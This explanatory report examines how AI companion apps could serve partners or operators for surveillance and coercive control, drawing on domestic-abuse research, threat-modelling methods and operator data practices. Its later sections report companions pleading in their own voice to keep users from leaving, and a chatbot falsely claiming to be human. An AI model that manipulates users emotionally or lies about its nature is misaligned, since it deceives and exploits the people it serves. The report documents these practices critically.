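# AI companions as instruments of covert surveillance and coercive control: threat models and safeguards

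## What AI companions, coercive control and threat models are

An AI companion is a generative chatbot with a persistent personality, offered or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and some people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions. Users may talk to a companion every day, and the service stores much of what they type. Anyone who can read those stored messages can monitor the user, and anyone who can change the companion's instructions can try to influence the user.

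Researchers have studied similar powers in other settings for years, chiefly where one partner uses phones, cameras or shared accounts to monitor and control the other. Their work uses terms such as coercive control, stalkerware and dual-use apps. Threat modelling, a method for working out who could do what to whom, comes from computer security.

### The parts of a companion and who can reach them

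Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 apps that met their definition, which requires a persistent character, open-ended conversation, and replies from a generative model instead of a script. The definition excludes ChatGPT and Claude because they consider these to lack a persistent social identity. Many people nevertheless use such general-purpose chatbots as companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) found that among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app. Shares from one online sample may not hold for all users, but counting only dedicated apps clearly leaves out much of the companionship people seek from AI.

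When a user types a message to an AI companion, the service's software adds other text to it: the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the user normally does not see; a description of the character; a few facts from persistent memory, such as the name of the user's sister or a recent quarrel; and the latest part of the conversation. A large language model, the program that generates text, receives all of this and produces the reply. The software saves the exchange in a chat log and may extract new facts from it for persistent memory. In ordinary use the model itself keeps nothing between replies, so the companion's character and memory carry over only through the text that the software supplies each time. Anyone who edits that text changes how the companion behaves, and the user sees only the resulting replies.

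Besides the user, four parties can be involved. The operator is the company or person who runs the service. A character creator writes a companion that other people talk to. The model supplier provides the language model and is sometimes the same company as the operator. The account administrator is the person who set up, pays for or manages the account or the device. Services differ, but these parties usually have the following access.

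| Part | Who can normally read it | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model supplier; anyone, if the supplier publishes the model's files | Model supplier; operator, by switching models or training one further |
| System prompt | Operator; model supplier, if its servers run the model | Operator |
| Character (name, personality, backstory, looks) | Operator and character creator; the user sees at least the public part | Operator and character creator; the user, for a companion of their own making |
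| Persistent memory | Operator; the user, in whole or in part | Operator; the user, where the app has an editing screen |
| Chat logs | User and operator; model supplier, for text its servers process | Operator; the user can often delete them |
| Notifications | User, operator and anyone who sees the phone's screen | Operator writes them; the user or device manager can switch them off |
| Payment | Whoever pays, the operator and the app store | Whoever pays, often the account administrator |
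| Login | Whoever knows the password or holds the unlocked phone | Operator; whoever controls the email address or phone number for password resets |

The operator has some control over every part. Character creators have less: they shape what their characters say to strangers but normally cannot read those chats. Their influence can still be considerable because customisation is what distinguishes companion apps, as *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five popular apps, points out.

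What an account administrator can see is harder to determine. Paying for a subscription or managing a phone does not by itself give access to the conversations, but a person who controls the recovery email address can usually reset the password and then see everything the user can see. One person may also hold several roles. A man who installs an app on his partner's phone, writes its character and keeps the password is both account administrator and character creator, and he can also sign in as the user. The operator can be a private person as well as a company, because some suppliers publish models that anyone can download. A person who runs a companion on one of these models has all the access that a company would have.

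### How many people use companions

Estimates of AI companion use among US adults range from 4% to 35%, and the wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) has the lowest figure. In that February 2026 survey, 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) has the highest figure. In that May poll of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried a companion app at least once, but only 8% called themselves frequent users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share at 27% of adults who use the internet, counting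 anyone who had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes.

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used a companion at least once. Their online panel leaned towards keen users of the technology: 92.7% had tried a chatbot, against 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Of those who had tried a companion, 44% used one at least weekly, or about 9% of the sample. Together with the Verasight and Pew figures, this suggests that fewer than 10% of adults use companions regularly and that many more have tried one.

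Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom's finding that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 use them for company or someone to talk to. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a survey in which a far higher share of US teens, 52%, regularly used AI for companionship, and another in which only 13% used it for emotional support. It also cites Replika's own report of more than 40 million users in 2025, a count that may include inactive users.

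What users confide matters for surveillance at least as much as how many users there are. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people, and the same share had found it very or moderately helpful for discussing problems in their romantic or sexual relationships. A chat log can therefore contain what someone has kept from a partner, including complaints about that partner. The logs can also be long. Participants in *Self-Expansion Through AI* talked with their companions for an average of 5.5 hours a week and had created them an average of 19 months earlier, though both figures varied widely between participants.

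### Coercive control

Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker, set out the concept of coercive control in a 2007 book. Until then, police and courts had mostly treated domestic abuse as a series of assaults and judged each by the injury it caused. Stark described a continuing pattern that takes away a person's liberty and aims "to strip away their sense of self" (quoted in *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*).

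Coercive control combines coercion, which Stark and Hester (2019) restate in *Coercive Control* as "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response", with control, or "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". Together they produce what Stark called a condition of unfreedom, which the victim experiences as entrapment. *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* divides the tactics the same way. Violence and intimidation work directly, while isolation, deprivation, exploitation and detailed regulation of daily life make the victim dependent on the abuser.

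The Irish Times' *Woman says ex-husband deserved tougher sentence for coercive control and assault* (2025) describes a Dublin case in which a man installed cameras in the couple's home that sent pictures to his phone. He restricted his wife's food and told her to stay indoors, and she said he did not allow her to talk to anyone. He also grabbed her arm and twisted it behind her back. He admitted coercive control and assault causing harm, and the court gave him concurrent sentences of 12 and 6 months, fully suspended. A list of assaults would include the arm-twisting but omit nearly everything else he did to control her daily life.

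Several findings support Stark's shift in focus from incidents to patterns. Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third of cases involve entrapment without any notable violence. They cite a Finnish survey in which older women whose partners had last assaulted them an average of ten years earlier reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still assaulting them. They also cite a study of 965 separated couples whom Arizona courts had ordered into mediation. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage.

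Researchers disagree about what counts as coercive control. Some reserve the term for the most severe partner violence, others for psychological abuse without violence. Critics of the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, in force since 2015, feared that a focus on patterns of behaviour would weaken the policing of ordinary assaults. Stark linked men's control of women to sexual inequality, and thought too little was known to say how coercive control worked in same-sex couples. *Coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, uses the term more broadly to include abuse of an elderly person by a relative who cares for them. How far the concept extends beyond a relationship between two people matters a great deal when software and companies are involved.

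In coercive control, abusers fit their tactics to the victim, using things that only someone close to them would know. Stark and Hester note that this makes the police's job harder, because the same act can be harmless in one home and menacing in another. An AI companion's memory holds the same sort of knowledge in searchable form.

### Stalkerware and dual-use apps

Stalkerware is software that lets one person monitor another person's device secretly and without their consent. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence stresses in its *Spyware/Stalkerware Overview* that it can hide on a phone or computer, gives no clear and lasting notice that it is there, and is usually hard to find and remove.

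Dual-use apps have a legitimate purpose, such as child safety or finding a lost phone, but can also be used to monitor a partner. The same overview mentions phone-finding features and family locator services. These need not be secret. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) includes a scenario in which a woman at first refuses to share her location with her boyfriend. He replies that if she loved him she would have nothing to hide, and she decides to turn on sharing and write him an apology. The app works as its maker intended and she has tapped "allow", so neither a malware scanner nor a record of consent would show anything wrong.

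### Threat models and STRIDE

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, what that adversary can do, and which defences apply. For example, a locked front door may be enough to protect a paper diary from a burglar. A flatmate has a key to the front door, so the diary needs its own lock. A violent partner can demand the key to the diary, and the lock itself may provoke him. Because these adversaries have different powers, a defence that works against one can fail or cause harm when used against another.

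Software engineers often start a threat model from a checklist such as STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each of its six categories has a clear counterpart in a companion service.

| Category | Meaning | Example in a companion service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A person signs in with the user's password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the facts in persistent memory |
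| Repudiation | Denying an act that nobody can prove | The service keeps no history of who edited the character |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | Chat logs reach someone whom the user never meant to see them |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone locks the user out or deletes the companion |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's role | A character creator obtains the operator's access to chats |

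STRIDE relies on designers knowing who should have which powers, and in a home they may not. If a husband opened and pays for the account his wife uses, the service may treat him as its rightful owner, so he can read her chats without breaking any rule the software enforces. Security researchers have responded with human-centred methods, such as HARMS, a checklist for abuse between people. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025), based on interviews with 23 researchers in this field, explains how such methods differ from systems threat modelling, which catalogues general threats and relies on engineers as the experts. Human-centred methods treat the people at risk as experts on their own situation and count emotional and relational harm as well as technical harm.

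### Three views of where the danger lies

People disagree about which adversary a threat model for AI companions should focus on. Some choose a person close to the user, such as a partner, former partner, parent or carer, who needs no technical skill because they know the password, pay the bill or can demand the phone. Others choose the operator, which already holds every user's conversations, writes the companion's instructions and may profit from both. Sceptics think the comparison with domestic abuse goes too far, because coercive control depends on a particular person whose anger the victim has reason to fear. They consider a manipulative product a different kind of wrong, however harmful it is.

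The disagreement is partly about whether companions can draw out secrets that people would otherwise keep, or shift their beliefs and conduct without their noticing. If companions can do neither, the sceptics have the stronger case. Otherwise, the next question is whether users, specialists or auditors could detect it. The rest of the disagreement is about remedies. A notice that someone else can read the chats prevents secret monitoring but does little for a person under pressure to agree to it, and laws that bind companies may not apply to a husband who has the password. Monitoring of conversations by the provider is the most divisive remedy, because it might reveal an abusive partner to the one party able to intervene but also lets the operator observe every user more closely. Redesign raises the same difficulty, since a chat log that the account administrator cannot open would help against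 a controlling partner but leave the operator's access unchanged.

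## The view that the main threat is someone close to the user

Those who put partners and relatives at the centre of the threat model start from their easier access. A husband may only need to pick up his wife's phone to read her conversations with an AI companion, while a stranger has to break into her account or the company's servers. Proponents can add that an operator storing millions of chat logs has no particular interest in whether one woman is planning to leave, but her husband does. He can also act on what he learns, because he lives with her, knows her friends and knows what frightens her.

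The same reasoning applies to relatives and carers. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) points out that disabled people face a wider pool of possible abusers, including carers, guardians and extended family. Parents and carers often have direct access to the app that controls a patient's medical device, and many such controllers have no password because entering one might delay life-saving care. A daughter who sets up an AI companion for her father with dementia would have similar access, for equally good reasons.

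Most of the evidence for this view concerns phones, shared accounts and smart-home devices. It is strong evidence of how abusers behave, but applying it to AI companions requires a further inference.

### What abusers do with phones and accounts

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues ran 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers who work with survivors. They recruited everyone through the city's five Family Justice Centers, which connect survivors with legal, housing and financial help. They identified 27 types of attack in about 1,000 pages of transcripts and sorted them into four categories: ownership-based access, account or device compromise, harmful messages or posts, and exposure of private information.

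Many abusers owned the phones or accounts their victims used. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a family phone plan that gave them details of her calls and texts. One survivor's husband had put her phone in his name, and the phone company would not let her change that. A case worker said that paying the bill gives a partner leverage, because if the woman leaves, he can cut off the only number her sick grandmother has for her.

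Other abusers got into the victim's own accounts. According to 28 participants, victims had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. When it turned bad, abusers often used threats or violence to get them. Another 26 participants reported "hacking", which usually meant guessing a password or answering a security question from personal knowledge. Once inside, abusers read messages, removed contacts and changed passwords. One tied the victim's Facebook account to a phone number he controlled, so the recovery codes went to him. Nine survivors said their abuser had found and deleted evidence of the abuse. One had kept a journal on her phone. Her abuser told her the phone needed an update, forced her to reveal the password and erased the journal.

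Abusers without any access could still send messages and expose secrets. Participants described victims who received more than 200 texts a day, and 28 said abusers had revealed, or threatened to reveal, private information, most often intimate images.

Very little of this took technical skill. Guessing a password, owning the account or setting up a fake profile is within reach of anyone who uses a phone, and for the rest abusers could find ready-made tools such as spyware, GPS trackers and services that disguise a caller's number. Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" because he stays within what the user interface offers. He is an authorised-user adversary, who has a valid login and the same powers as the user, and does not look for software flaws that would give him more.

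The counts show how many participants mentioned each attack, and a case worker may have had dozens of clients in mind, so the counts do not measure how common each attack is among couples, or even among abusive couples. All the survivors were women who had sought help, and all but one had stopped living with the abuser. Participants also suspected spyware more often than anyone confirmed it (15 to 3). None of this weakens the main finding, because people who overestimate their abuser's technical skill would be unlikely to report so many attacks that required no such skill.

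### Threat models for an abuser with a valid login

Most digital products rely on what *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) calls an authentication model. A password keeps out unauthorized people, and the system trusts whoever gets past it. An abusive partner often gets past it legitimately, because he bought the device, set it up or talked the victim into sharing her login details. The nearest idea in computer security is the insider threat, but researchers almost always use that term for a disgruntled or careless employee, not a family member. Slupska's 2019 review of 40 papers on smart-home security found only one that addressed partner violence, and that paper dismissed the risk.

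Slupska and Tanczer therefore built a model around five threats:

- Ownership-based access: the abuser owns the device or account, and can track the victim or stop her using it.
- Account or device compromise: he guesses or coerces her login details, then monitors her, steals data or locks her out.
- Harmful messages: he contacts her, her family or her employer against her will.
- Exposure of information: he publishes private material about her, or threatens to.
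- Gaslighting: he uses the device's functions to make her doubt her sanity or her control over her home.

Gaslighting is the main addition to the categories that Freed and colleagues used. To show how the threats arise from ordinary design, Slupska and Tanczer worked through an imaginary but typical smart lock, which people open with a phone app. A Guest can lock and unlock the door. An Owner can also read the log of who came and went, invite new users and remove existing ones. The person who installs the lock becomes an Owner by default. If that person is abusive, he can use the app's normal functions to see when his partner leaves and returns, or delete her access and shut her out of her own home. He can also unlock the door remotely just before she arrives, so that she thinks she forgot to lock it or that the lock is faulty. Slupska and Tanczer also cite research that men are more likely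 than women to set up and maintain smart-home technology, so the default tends to favour men.

STRIDE, the standard security checklist, covers threats from people close to the user poorly. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) places only two of the five threats within STRIDE: account compromise, under elevation of privilege, and exposure of information, under information disclosure. STRIDE has no category for an owner who uses the powers the product gave him, a cruel message sent through a working channel, or gaslighting. This count is a little harsh, since a designer could classify some gaslighting as tampering, but STRIDE still misses the owner of the smart lock, who has permission for everything he does with it.

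### HARMS and the smart speaker

Turk, Talas and Hutchings, then all at Cambridge, designed HARMS to fill the gap. The name stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. A designer asks what one user of a product could do to another under each heading. They tried it on a voice-controlled smart speaker like those Amazon and Google sell.

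| Category | What the designer asks | What an abuser could do with a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Which channels could carry harmful messages? Which features could cause a disturbance? | Have abusive messages read aloud, set alarms late at night, flicker the lights or make the house uncomfortably hot |
| Access and infiltration | Can someone get in without permission, let others in, or permanently hold more power than other users? | Speak commands that send messages, buy things or change plans through the owner's account |
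| Restrictions | Can one user limit or remove another's access? | Give another adult a child's account and impose parental controls on it |
| Manipulation and tampering | Can someone alter information to make another user doubt themselves, or obtain information to coerce them? | Delete alarms and calendar entries so that a partner misses appointments and comes to believe they are disorganised |
| Surveillance | Can someone observe daily life, read logs or reach personal data? | Listen to the room through a "drop-in" call that nobody has to answer, or read what others have asked the device |

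Turk and colleagues then analysed the same speaker with STRIDE. With both methods, they identified risks from the query history and from a stranger using the owner's account by voice. STRIDE also led them to attacks on hardware and code, including a disconnected mute button, a hidden microphone, a fake software update and voice commands sent by laser. Those attacks are real but take skill and effort, and a partner who can already open the query history has little reason to bother with them. Harassment is the only HARMS category with no STRIDE equivalent, while HARMS lacks a category for repudiation, the problem of proving who did something, which matters a good deal when two people share a login.

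HARMS defines surveillance as observing others without their knowledge, which is too narrow for coercive control because many abusers make sure the victim knows about the monitoring. A designer who looked only for secret monitoring would miss a man who asks to see his partner's chats every evening.

Turk and Talas (2026), in *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling*, recommend using HARMS alongside STRIDE during design and expect this to take companies little extra effort. As an example of what happens without such planning, they cite Apple's AirTag, a tracker for lost belongings that stalkers soon adopted. Makers of such trackers added protections after heavy press coverage, then had to fix them because the first versions worked badly. The argument for starting early is persuasive, but Turk and Talas invented HARMS and carried out the smart-speaker demonstration themselves.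 The demonstration shows that HARMS can produce a useful list of threats, but it does not show that a product team using it would find more threats or build a safer product.

### When the administrator is the abuser

Account administrators are the hardest case for this kind of design because security systems exist partly to protect their control. Hutchings (2026) argues in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that features meant to keep a home, device or user secure make people living with an abusive partner less secure. For example, an abusive husband can use his doorbell camera to see when his wife goes out and who visits her, and the account's security makes it harder for her to stop him.

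Hutchings gives several reasons why the usual defences fail here. Security software looks for malicious behaviour, but a father who checks that his child has reached school and a man who checks where his girlfriend is may use the same function in the same way. Removing the function would also take it away from the father. Terms of service may forbid tracking people without consent, but the company verifies the purchaser's credit card without ever asking the person being tracked for consent. Permission requests and privacy notices mean little when the abuser holds the device they appear on. And the administrator keeps his powers by default after the couple separate, which is often the most dangerous time for a survivor.

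Hutchings, a co-author of HARMS, makes this argument in a short position paper that reports no new data. Her claim that care and control are technically indistinguishable holds for a single location check, but probably goes too far as a general rule. If a service's records show that the monitored person is 35, there is some reason to treat the monitoring differently from a parent's monitoring of a child, even if the service cannot detect whether the adult agreed to it. Her point about the purchaser's credit card is harder to answer, and it applies directly to any companion subscription that one person buys for another.

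### Documented cases involving chatbots

Partners do read each other's conversations with AI. In the October 2026 TIME article *The New Relationship Minefield*, Haupt reported that people were discovering painful secrets this way. The accounts are mostly anonymous and hard to check, but people gained access in similar ways.

The Mary Sue's *Boyfriend's ChatGPT history revealed the one line that destroyed this woman's relationship* reports that Lindsey Hall borrowed her boyfriend's laptop when her phone died and found he had told ChatGPT he was "just not proud of her". The relationship ended. In a letter in HealthyWomen's *How Is AI Affecting Sex and Relationships*, the writer describes picking up a partner's phone to help a son with homework, scrolling back and finding pages of intimate conversation with a chatbot. Kim Da-un (2026), in *남편이 사람 아닌 것과 바람 났습니다…어떻게 받아들여야*, relays an anonymous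 post by a woman in South Korea who said she opened her husband's phone while he slept and read his declarations of love to Gemini, Google's chatbot, to which he had given a woman's name. Kim notes that people online disputed whether the post was genuine.

Two further accounts suggest why such records matter to a controlling partner. Lenta.ru's *Мужчина прочитал переписку жены с ChatGPT и узнал неприятную правду* (2026) repeats a Reddit post by a man who read his wife's ChatGPT conversations and learned that she had stayed married to him because she lacked the money to divorce. An abusive husband who learned this would know that his financial control was working. Kim Min-jeong's *아내가 AI와 대화한 목록 보고 충격...불륜 알았습니다* (2026) retells a case from a Korean legal-advice radio programme, in which a man whose wife had suddenly asked for a divorce found signs of an affair in her chatbot records. The article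 raises the question of whether the records could serve as evidence in court.

These stories involve suspicion, accident and snooping, and are not evidence of coercive control. They do show that a partner needs no special software to read what someone has confided to a chatbot. There appear to be no reports of someone secretly changing a partner's chatbot memory or settings. That may be because it rarely happens, because chatbots with lasting memory are fairly new, or because the people affected do not notice.

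In the better-documented cases, the abuser uses a chatbot of his own. In jessmaeve's *Chapter One*, a survivor describes how her partner of 23 years made her friends and family call a number that recorded and transcribed every conversation. He gave the transcripts to ChatGPT for "tone analysis", built a custom model to comb through her journals and poems, and presented the results as the truth about her. When she disagreed, he treated her explanations as excuses. In the podcast episode *Weaponising AI*, a journalist who had interviewed several women in similar situations says that ChatGPT in many ways became the abuser's ally. One of the women, Molly, briefly wondered whether the chatbot's assessment of her was reasonable.

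Both accounts show that some abusers will go to considerable trouble to collect a partner's private words and use them against her, though neither involves access to the woman's own chatbot. The partner in jessmaeve's account had to record phone calls and gather journals. An AI companion's chat log would have given him much of that material in one place.

*Considerations of using AI chatbots*, a support-service guide for survivors, already warns that an abuser with access to the phone may be able to read the chats, including any safety plan.

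### A companion on a partner's account

Suppose a woman talks every day to an AI companion that her partner chose and set up for her. He registered it with his email address and pays for it with his card. She uses it on her own phone, with the login he created. No one knows how many people use a companion on someone else's account.

Published accounts support two of the powers he would have. Partners have read ChatGPT and Gemini conversations on a phone or laptop within reach. Account settings can also hold the text that gives a companion its character. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* describes Ayrin, a married woman who spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo, a ChatGPT boyfriend she had created by typing instructions into the software's "personalization" settings. The rest of what follows is inference from how accounts usually work and from abuse through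 other technologies, and the details would vary between apps.

The partner could harass her through the companion itself. Since he shares her login, he could write in her conversations or change the character's instructions so that it belittles her. She would notice the insults but might blame the app, because a companion's manner can also shift when the operator changes the model. No known case of such harassment involves a companion. The closest parallel is in a study by Freed and colleagues, whose participants described abusers writing to victims' friends from the victims' own accounts to damage the friendships.

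He has access from the start, so the useful question for a designer is how far he could extend it. He could probably sign in on his own phone, stay signed in after the couple separate and pass the password to someone else. Chayn's *Someone accessed my accounts without my permission*, a guide from a nonprofit that supports survivors, lists strange login alerts among the signs of intrusion. Here, those alerts would go to his email address, as would the password reset link if she tried to shut him out. She might discover a second device if the app lists signed-in devices and she knows where to look, but he could easily explain it because the account is his.

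Restrictions would be the easiest to notice. He could change the password, stop paying or delete the companion along with its history, and if the app has parental controls, he might be able to apply them to her. She would notice being locked out, although a cancelled subscription looks much like an expired card. Abusers have done all of this with phones and social media accounts. It is a small inference that they could do the same with a companion, because it requires only the ordinary powers of a paying customer. The loss could be severe for someone as attached as Ayrin was to Leo, so the threat of deletion would be useful to him even if he never carried it out.

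Manipulation is the category where a companion differs most from a smart speaker. A man who deletes calendar entries can make his partner doubt her memory. If he can edit the companion's instructions or persistent memory, he might have it tell her, in a voice she trusts, that she is forgetful or that her sister is a bad influence. Ayrin's case shows that text in the settings can shape what a chatbot says to its user. It does not show that a partner has ever rewritten such text, or that the user would believe the result. The woman might sense that the companion had changed, and might find the new text if she opened the settings. But it would be hard to prove who wrote it, because the service would record both people as one user. HARMS has no category for repudiation, so a designer who also ran STRIDE would be more likely to catch this problem.

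Surveillance is the best-supported threat, at least where a partner can pick up the user's phone. The shared login suggests that he could also read her conversations from his own device. He could see what she has said about him, whom she has talked to and whether she is thinking of leaving. Torek (2025), a technology safety specialist at the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, writes in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* that survivors use chatbots to look for information on restraining orders, shelters, custody and safety planning. A companion with persistent memory could make surveillance easier still, because he could ask it about her and it might answer from what she had told it, as though she were asking.

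She would probably see no trace of any of this. In a messaging app, a new message marked as read before she opens it may reveal that someone else has seen it, but in a companion app she has normally read every reply already. Her only warning sign may be one that Chayn lists, which is that someone brings up conversations nobody has shared with them. Many participants in Freed and colleagues' research who couldn't explain how someone knew such things suspected spyware. Checking her phone for spyware would find nothing, because he read everything through the app she uses herself.

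## The view that the operator is the main threat

People who see the operator as the main threat argue that it has easier access to users' conversations than an abusive partner does. A partner needs a woman's password or phone to read what she writes to an AI companion, while the operator receives every message on its servers and routinely keeps a record.

### What the operator has without trying

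Liu, Rao and colleagues, in *No Privacy Among Spies*, examined 14 leading Android stalkerware apps and described how people use them. An abuser pays a vendor, typically $30 to $100 a month, and gets hold of the victim's phone long enough to install the app and approve its access requests. The app then sends her messages, photos, call logs and location to the vendor's servers, and he reads them on a website. Most of the 14 apps hide their icons.

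A companion's operator gets its record of users from what they type. It usually lacks their call logs and precise locations, but it has what they write when they think nobody else will read it, including things some of them would not tell another person.

Unlike stalkerware, a companion also talks to the user every day. If a partner rewrites the companion's settings, the user may open them and find the new text. The operator can make the same change in the system prompt, which the user cannot see, and can make it for one person or for everyone at once.

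One objection to this view is that a company takes no interest in any one woman. Proponents can answer that it has an interest in keeping her talking and paying, and that software can tailor its efforts to each user without any employee singling her out. They can add that a company can go bankrupt, sell its archive or lose it to a hacker, and that the next holder may use the archive for purposes the company never intended.

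### What 30 companion apps collect

Brigham and colleagues divided their threat model into two parts. The first covers harm that an app does to its own users, whether deliberately, through manipulative design, or through carelessness with their data. The second covers harm that a malicious user could do to someone outside the app, for instance by making a companion from that person's photograph. Fourteen of the apps they examined allowed this, and five of those also let users control the companion's body or clothing, which creates a risk of fake intimate images. Neither part covers a husband who uses his wife's password to read her chats, so the study is much more relevant to operators than to partners who eavesdrop.

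The researchers searched Apple's and Google's stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and found 881 listings, from which they drew their 489 apps. They chose 30 for close study: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from everything below. In December 2025 one researcher signed up for each app, created a companion where possible, sent nine scripted messages, including "Are you human?" and "im depressed", and then tried to delete the account. A researcher read the apps' policies the following month.

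They found privacy policies for 27 of the apps. In these, 19 operators disclose collecting users' conversations with companions, and 19 disclose collecting images users upload or generate. The others may do the same under broader wording. Nine operators explicitly say they use such content to train AI models, while 14 use vaguer phrases, such as "improving our services", that could include training. Only Grok's policies let users opt out of training and keep using the service.

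Eleven operators warn users not to put personal information in their chats, though some apply the warning only to users who don't consent to its processing. Tolan describes its companions as friends but forbids users from entering any personal data, so users can't confide in them without breaking the rule. The operator still receives the disclosures that make the product work, but under its terms the user is responsible for making them.

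Both stores also publish privacy labels, which rely on what developers report about their own apps. Seventeen of the sampled apps had a label in Google's store. The operators of three reported that they do not encrypt data in transit, so someone on the same wifi network might be able to read it. Four operators offered no way to request deletion, and a fifth did not specify. Encryption in transit would not stop the operator from reading messages, because it protects them only on their way to the operator's servers.

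The labels were least informative about users' sexuality. Seven apps asked which gender users wanted to talk to, and seven asked about sexual or romantic interests. BALA AI's options included "secret affair" and "domination". Apple's label has a category for sensitive information, which includes sexual orientation, but only one of the apps that asked these questions reported collecting sensitive information.

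Some operators rewarded users for disclosing personal information. Linky AI gave users in-app currency for uploading photos, for verifying their photo and gender, and for supplying their height, weight and occupation. PolyBuzz heavily discounted its currency for people who linked a credit card. It was also the only app to ask for the user's location, which would help train its algorithm, according to its policy. The rewards are small and users can refuse them, but they show that these operators wanted more information than people would volunteer in conversation.

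Fourteen of the 30 apps displayed a notice that the companion or its output was AI. Nine put it at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of view, and only two kept a notice visible throughout. Asking the companion may not help. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking a Character.AI chatbot in November 2026 whether it was human, and it replied, "Yes, I am." Character.AI's chatbots play fictional characters, so many users will treat this answer as part of the fiction, but someone who sincerely wants to know gets the same answer.

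The researchers also found that operators already speak through the companion for commercial ends. When someone tried to leave the chat, two apps displayed a plea, written as if from the companion, suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". EVA AI Girlfriend advertised its paid subscription in the companion's voice. Replika's account deletion screen showed the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" These tactics are crude, and experiments would be needed to show whether they work.

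### Developers who read private chats

Brigham and colleagues worked from screens, policies and labels, which don't show who opens the chat logs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) provides some evidence of who does, because its reporter interviewed four people who had built companion or roleplay sites.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. When the Bureau spoke to him, the site had nearly 400 users and about 5,000 messages. On a video call, he showed the reporter the page where he follows users' activity and told her that he reads their conversations. Users also upload photos, about a third of which the site had tagged as intimate. The site displayed the claim "All conversations are encrypted" and a promise that nobody else would learn what users said to a companion. Both statements were false.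 Campo said he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible, but he could still read the conversations if he kept the keys.

He had also set up automatic emails to users who had not replied for several days. The software based each email on the person's last conversation, and his sample message was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" A woman might find this message affectionate coming from her companion, but if her estranged husband sent it, she would know that he had been reading something private. The software can use what she said about her boss even if nobody at Seewa AI cares about it, which weakens the objection that operators take no interest in individuals.

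Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter in London, told the Bureau that he had read many of his users' chats and found some of them disturbing. Most were romantic or sexual roleplay. He said the site has 100,000 users, and he has since sold it to a buyer whose name is not public. If the sale included the chat logs, those users have no obvious way to find out who can read them now. In Romania, Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife personally read conversations that their app, AICHIKI, flags for review. They do this to moderate the service, but it still exposes users' conversations to two strangers.

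Much of the demand for such sites comes from people leaving Character.AI, which stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in 2025. Dennis Colley, the Canadian developer of HereHaven, was open about wanting those users and described his core audience as "16 to 25, give or take". A safety measure at a large company thus led some young people to sites where one person might run the service, set the rules and read the logs.

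Four developers who agreed to an interview cannot represent the whole industry, and large companies may restrict which employees can open a chat. On a site with 400 users, though, one man can read everything a particular user has written. If he knew her, he would have both an operator's access and an acquaintance's motives. The Bureau did not report such a case; the possibility is an inference from the access that Campo and Luong described.

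### When the record changes hands

Character.AI went into bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chat archive was among the assets a buyer could acquire. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that the company stores every exchange on its servers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes an archive covering more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The archive links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some chats are with characters posing as therapists or physicians, and some concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

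Users had reason to expect otherwise. Character.AI's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, quotes a Justice Department filing in which one of the company's chatbots promised, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." A language model produces such a reply because it suits the conversation, regardless of what the company does with its logs, but the user has still received a promise of confidentiality from the chatbot she confides in.

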